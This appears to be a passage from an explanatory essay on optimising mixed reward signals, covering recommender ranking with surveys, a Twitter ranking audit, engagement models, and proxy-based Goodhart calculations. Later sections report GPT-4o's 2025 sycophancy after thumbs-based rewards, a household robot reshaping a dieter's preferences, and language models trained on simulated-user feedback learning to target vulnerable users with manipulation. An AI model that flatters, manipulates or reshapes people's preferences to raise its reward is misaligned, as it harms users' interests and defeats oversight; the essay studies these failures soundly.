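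Experience favours the novels if Tom's shame is brief. If a few hours of delight lead to a week of feeling contemptible, it may favour stopping, though his experience would be better still if he kept reading without shame. A robot that maximised his experience would therefore have a reason to try to change his values, which many people would find more intrusive than buying or refusing to buy a novel. Tom's meta-preferences might permit this if he wishes he could relax about his reading. If he is proud of his high standards, they would instead favour removing his pleasure in the novels.

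Suppose that Tom spends his weekends humiliating strangers online, and that he likes, wants and disapproves of this exactly as strongly as he does the novels. Most of us would side with his disapproval this time. A rule based only on how strongly he likes, wants and approves of something has to treat both pastimes alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. To tell them apart, someone has to judge whether each pastime deserves his disapproval, using something other than the three measurements.

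## What happens when a system optimises a mixed signal?

A bookshop that looked at Tom's purchases would offer him more romance novels, while one that asked what he wanted to read would offer him history. Video and social media platforms have the same problem with many users, who watch things they later say they didn't want to see. Several large platforms therefore combine behaviour and survey answers into a single score and rank content by it. This score is in effect a reward function based on two of the three kinds of evidence. Errors in the score matter more once a system optimises it, because the highest-scoring items are often the ones it overrates most.

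### From a few survey answers to everyone's feed

*On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) describes how YouTube changed the signals it uses to rank videos. Clicks were a poor guide because people clicked on videos with misleading titles. YouTube added viewing time in 2012, and the number of views immediately fell by 20%. Viewing time was misleading too, since people sometimes stay up late watching random videos and regret it. YouTube now also asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

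Few people fill in these surveys, so the platforms have to generalise from those who do.

1. The platform shows a short survey to a random sample of users. For Reels, the short videos on Facebook, Meta asks how well a video matches the user's interests, on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026).
2. It trains a model to predict the answers from data about the user, the video and the user's behaviour.
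3. The model predicts an answer for every user and video, including users who have never answered a survey.
4. The prediction enters the ranking score with a weight.

A simple version of the score looks like this:

score = w₁ × probability of a click + w₂ × expected viewing time + w₃ × predicted survey answer + …

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which were already using such surveys. A ranking algorithm is usually a weighted sum at its core, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. One platform said that its predictions of people's survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. That is low but can still be useful. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the 10% of videos with the highest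 predictions will get answers that average about a third of a standard deviation above the overall mean.

The predicted survey answers also depend partly on behaviour. Meta (2026) calls survey feedback "extremely sparse" and feeds its existing predictions of user events into the model that predicts survey answers. This is sensible engineering, but it means the survey term partly repeats what the rest of the score already contains, much as a decoder trained on ratings repeats the ratings.

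The weights matter as much as the predictions. Cunningham and colleagues write that platforms often want the weights that maximise long-run retention, and that there is no agreed way to estimate them. A platform that sets its weights this way uses what users say they prefer only to predict what they will do, and does not treat satisfying those preferences as a goal in itself. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) explicitly links users' opinions of single items to whether they return, and reports that a survey-based adjustment to the ranking increased engagement and retention while reducing low-quality content. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) also claims gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction. These results are useful because in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey answers improve retention, although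 the evidence for Reels comes from the company that built the system.

A survey's wording determines which kind of preference it measures. Asking whether a video was funny comes close to measuring liking, while asking whether it was worth the viewer's time comes closer to measuring approving. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through three grades of "good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues mention a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook had already decided what to demote and wanted a question that would support the decision.

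However, YouTube doesn't rely only on its users' signals. It points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but it uses human evaluators' judgements to demote such videos.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a ranking based on behaviour serves people's stated preferences. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it, how it made them feel and whether it was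 political.

Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The tweets it selected expressed more anger than the latest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Such hostility appeared in 11.6% of the selected tweets, compared with 8.5% of the latest ones. Participants also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection.

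Participants said they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection across all tweets, and preferred the latest tweets only for political content. Milli and colleagues write in their summary that the algorithm does not cater to what users say they want, but these results are more mixed. The supplement to their preprint gives the percentages.

| Answer to "do you want to be shown tweets like this?" | Latest tweets | Algorithm's selection |
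|---|---|---|
| All tweets: yes | 63% | 65% |
| All tweets: no | 13% | 13% |
| Political tweets: yes | 60% | 56% |
| Political tweets: no | 16% | 22% |

An improvement of two percentage points over showing the latest tweets is still a poor result for an algorithm that can choose from far more material. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it matched what they did better than what they said they wanted.

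Milli and colleagues then used the same answers to simulate a different ranking. They pooled each person's roughly twenty tweets and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but they were less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the reader's political opponents. They showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side, which readers apparently didn't mind.

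When several tweets had the same answer, Milli and colleagues broke the tie in favour of tweets without political hostility instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more tweets from their own side. Ties must have been common, because people said yes to nearly two thirds of the tweets and only ten of about twenty could be shown. However, the researchers chose the goal of reducing hostility without asking participants whether they shared it.

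The simulation probably shows more than a platform could achieve with the same tweets, because it used each person's actual answers. A real platform would have to rely mostly on predictions, and with a correlation of 0.2 these would often be wrong. But a platform could choose from thousands of tweets, including civil ones from the other side. Nobody used the new ranking, so the study can't show whether people would have kept coming back to it.

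### When longer visits mean less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims to make its users as well off as possible but can observe only their engagement. The users have inconsistent preferences, so what they do in the moment can differ from what they want. In the model, some users have long sessions but get very little out of them, and some changes to the platform steadily raise engagement until users suddenly quit.

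A simplified example with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Alice opens a video app because the first video is worth 4 points to her. Each further video takes away a point because she loses sleep. After each video, there is some chance that she watches another on impulse. Otherwise, she stops to think and closes the app.

| Chance that impulse carries her on | Average videos per visit | Value of a visit to Alice |
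|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3 |
| 75% | 4 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | −5 |

If the platform makes its videos harder to resist, her visits keep getting longer. Above 80%, she would be better off never opening the app, so one calm morning she deletes it, although the platform's data had shown only improvement until then.

Longer visits can also be good for her. If every further video added a point instead of taking one away, a visit at 75% would be worth 7 points, and at 90% it would be worth 13. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whether more engagement makes users happier depends on how the platform changes its content to get it. The platform can't tell which case applies from the length of a visit alone.

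Alice's decision to come back is more informative, because she makes it away from the videos. *System-2 recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea. Its name refers to psychology's distinction between fast, impulsive thinking (system 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (system 2). As Milli and colleagues describe it, the method models when users return to judge whether the recommendations fit their deeper preferences. It uses a *point process*, a model of when events happen. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses a related model in which a user's rate of visits rises if the benefit she gets from the content is above a certain threshold, and falls if it is below. Such a model would give quite different results for two people who each watched for an hour if one came back the next day and the other a month later.

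Some evidence from real platforms supports looking further ahead. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months. When Facebook removed some of its quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Companies usually decide whether to launch a change using tests that last a week or two, so they could easily make the wrong decision in both cases.

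Returning is still behaviour, though, and impulse can affect it too. An addict who no longer enjoys a drug also comes back to it every day. Conversely, someone who finds a good plumber through an app may not need the app again for years, even though it served her perfectly. A system that optimises return visits could also raise them with notifications or cliffhangers, which would make the visits a weaker sign of whether people value what they watch.

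### Thumbs up for flattery

Companies that train chatbots also combine several signals, and this went wrong at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, encourage their doubts and anger, and urge them to act on impulse. This tendency to please people at the expense of the truth or their own interests is called *sycophancy*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

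OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training process in which the model writes several responses and the system rates them using a set of reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

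OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that users sometimes favour agreeable responses, so the thumbs data probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gives no weights or measurements, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward.

The tests before the release didn't stop it. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly repeated the measure that the model had just been trained to increase, and it should be expected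 to do well on them.

OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some users try new versions early, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the user trials looked good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI didn't promise to stop using thumbs data, which is worth keeping because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

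### When do more proxies help?

Under *Goodhart's law*, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. Nandi claims that adding more proxies for a person's true happiness weakens this effect. That is true in some conditions, and a small calculation shows which ones.

Suppose a robot chooses from 100 possible actions by picking the one with the highest average score across its proxies. The actions' true values have a standard deviation of 1, and each proxy equals the true value plus an error that also has a standard deviation of 1. If the true values and errors follow bell curves, the expected results are as follows.

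| Proxies | Measured value of the chosen action | True value |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Three with independent errors | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Three with errors correlated at 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Three with identical errors | 3.5 | 1.8 |

A robot that could see the true values would get 2.5. Using three proxies with independent errors instead of one closes more than half of the gap to that result, because an action that looks too good on one proxy usually doesn't on the others. The claim therefore holds to the extent that the errors are independent, and if they are identical, the extra proxies add nothing.

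Optimisation can also produce actions that raise every proxy at once, even if the proxies' errors seemed independent in earlier data. Suppose Alice shows an assistant a business plan with a serious flaw, and the assistant's reward is the average of her rating, how much she keeps using the assistant and how pleased she looks.

| Response | Rating | Use | Pleasure | Average | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
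| Points out the flaw | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.0 | 8 |
| Is vague and begs for a high rating | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4.3 | 3 |
| Calls the plan brilliant | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 2 |

As long as the assistant hasn't discovered flattery, the extra proxies work as Nandi hoped, because the average favours honesty where the rating alone would favour begging. Once the assistant discovers flattery, the average favours flattery, and Alice ends up slightly worse off than if the assistant had used only her rating.

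Nandi also argued for using several proxies because a conflict between them warns of a possible mistake. In this example, the three measures agree perfectly about flattery and differ a little about the honest response, so an assistant that checked with Alice only when they conflicted would flatter her without asking.

Adding a measure that flattery lowers helps if it has enough weight. Suppose an expert scores the honest response 9 for accuracy and the flattering one 1. If accuracy has the same weight as each of the other measures, flattery still wins, with an average of 6.25 to 6. For honesty to win, accuracy needs more than 1.125 times the weight of each other measure. If the designers then add return visits as another measure, with 5 for honesty and 8 for flattery, this threshold rises to 1.5, so an accuracy weight of 1.25 is no longer enough. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update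 describes this kind of effect, in which a new signal weakens an old one without anyone deciding to make the old one less important.

The number of proxies therefore matters less than whether the same trick can raise all of them. Ratings, use and smiles all record how Alice responds to an answer soon after she gets it. A rating six months later, when she knows how the business has done, would probably be a better addition than another three immediate ones. But it would be slow and expensive to collect, which may be why companies rely so much on immediate feedback.

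### Systems that change what they measure

A system can also increase its reward by changing the person. Milli and colleagues acknowledge a mild form of this in their audit. They used the latest tweets from accounts people follow as a baseline for people's own choices. But people are more likely to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so over time it influences whom they follow.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats a person's reward function as part of the state, so an AI system's actions can change it. The paper argues that methods which assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want.

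For example, suppose salad is worth 3 points a week to the dieter and cake is worth −2. Her household robot could serve her salad, or it could spend a week leaving pictures of cake around the house. The pictures are worth nothing to her that week, but they change her preferences so that cake is worth 5 points a week and salad nothing. Scored by her preferences at the time, ten weeks of salad would give 30 points, and a week of pictures followed by nine weeks of cake would give 45. By her original preferences, the cake would be worth −18. At the end, she says she loves cake, chooses it and smiles when she eats it, so all three kinds of evidence indicate that the robot is doing well.

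The result depends on how far ahead the robot plans. Over two weeks, salad still wins 6 points to 5, but over three weeks the pictures win 10 to 9. A short planning horizon therefore gives some protection against this kind of influence, but it would also prevent the robot from doing useful things whose benefits take time to appear.

Judging everything by the dieter's original preferences would rule out the pictures, but it would also count against helping her learn to love an art form, even though she might be glad of it later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences can change, and find that each either allows some undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

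Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested for such behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving normally with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily miss the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how easily real people would be manipulated.

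Experiments on real platforms have mostly found small effects on people's attitudes. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift broad measures, such as wellbeing or political polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary feeds, but the experiments compare people who have all used the same platform for years, so they would miss any change that has already happened to everyone. They also don't test a system aimed at changing a particular person.

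Bodily signals might give a system an even easier way to raise its reward. McDuff and Kapoor treated a high pulse amplitude as a sign of calm, and warming a driver's hands can raise it without making the road any safer. A robot rewarded when its owner's EEG shows no response to a mistake could get that reward by dropping plates only while she is looking away. In the experiments with simulated robots and cars described earlier, the rewards came from old recordings or from models trained on them. Nothing the learner did could affect anyone's body, so the experiments could not have revealed such behaviour.

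YouTube and OpenAI have published accounts of systems that use what people do and say, but these accounts mention no measurements of the body. YouTube's more recent page, *Recommendations*, still lists viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes, subscriptions and satisfaction surveys. None of these documents describes a deployed system that uses all three kinds of evidence, though another company may have one. Twitter's algorithm probably came closer to using a bodily signal when it predicted whether someone would linger on a tweet. Lingering is partly involuntary, but it is as ambiguous as gaze.
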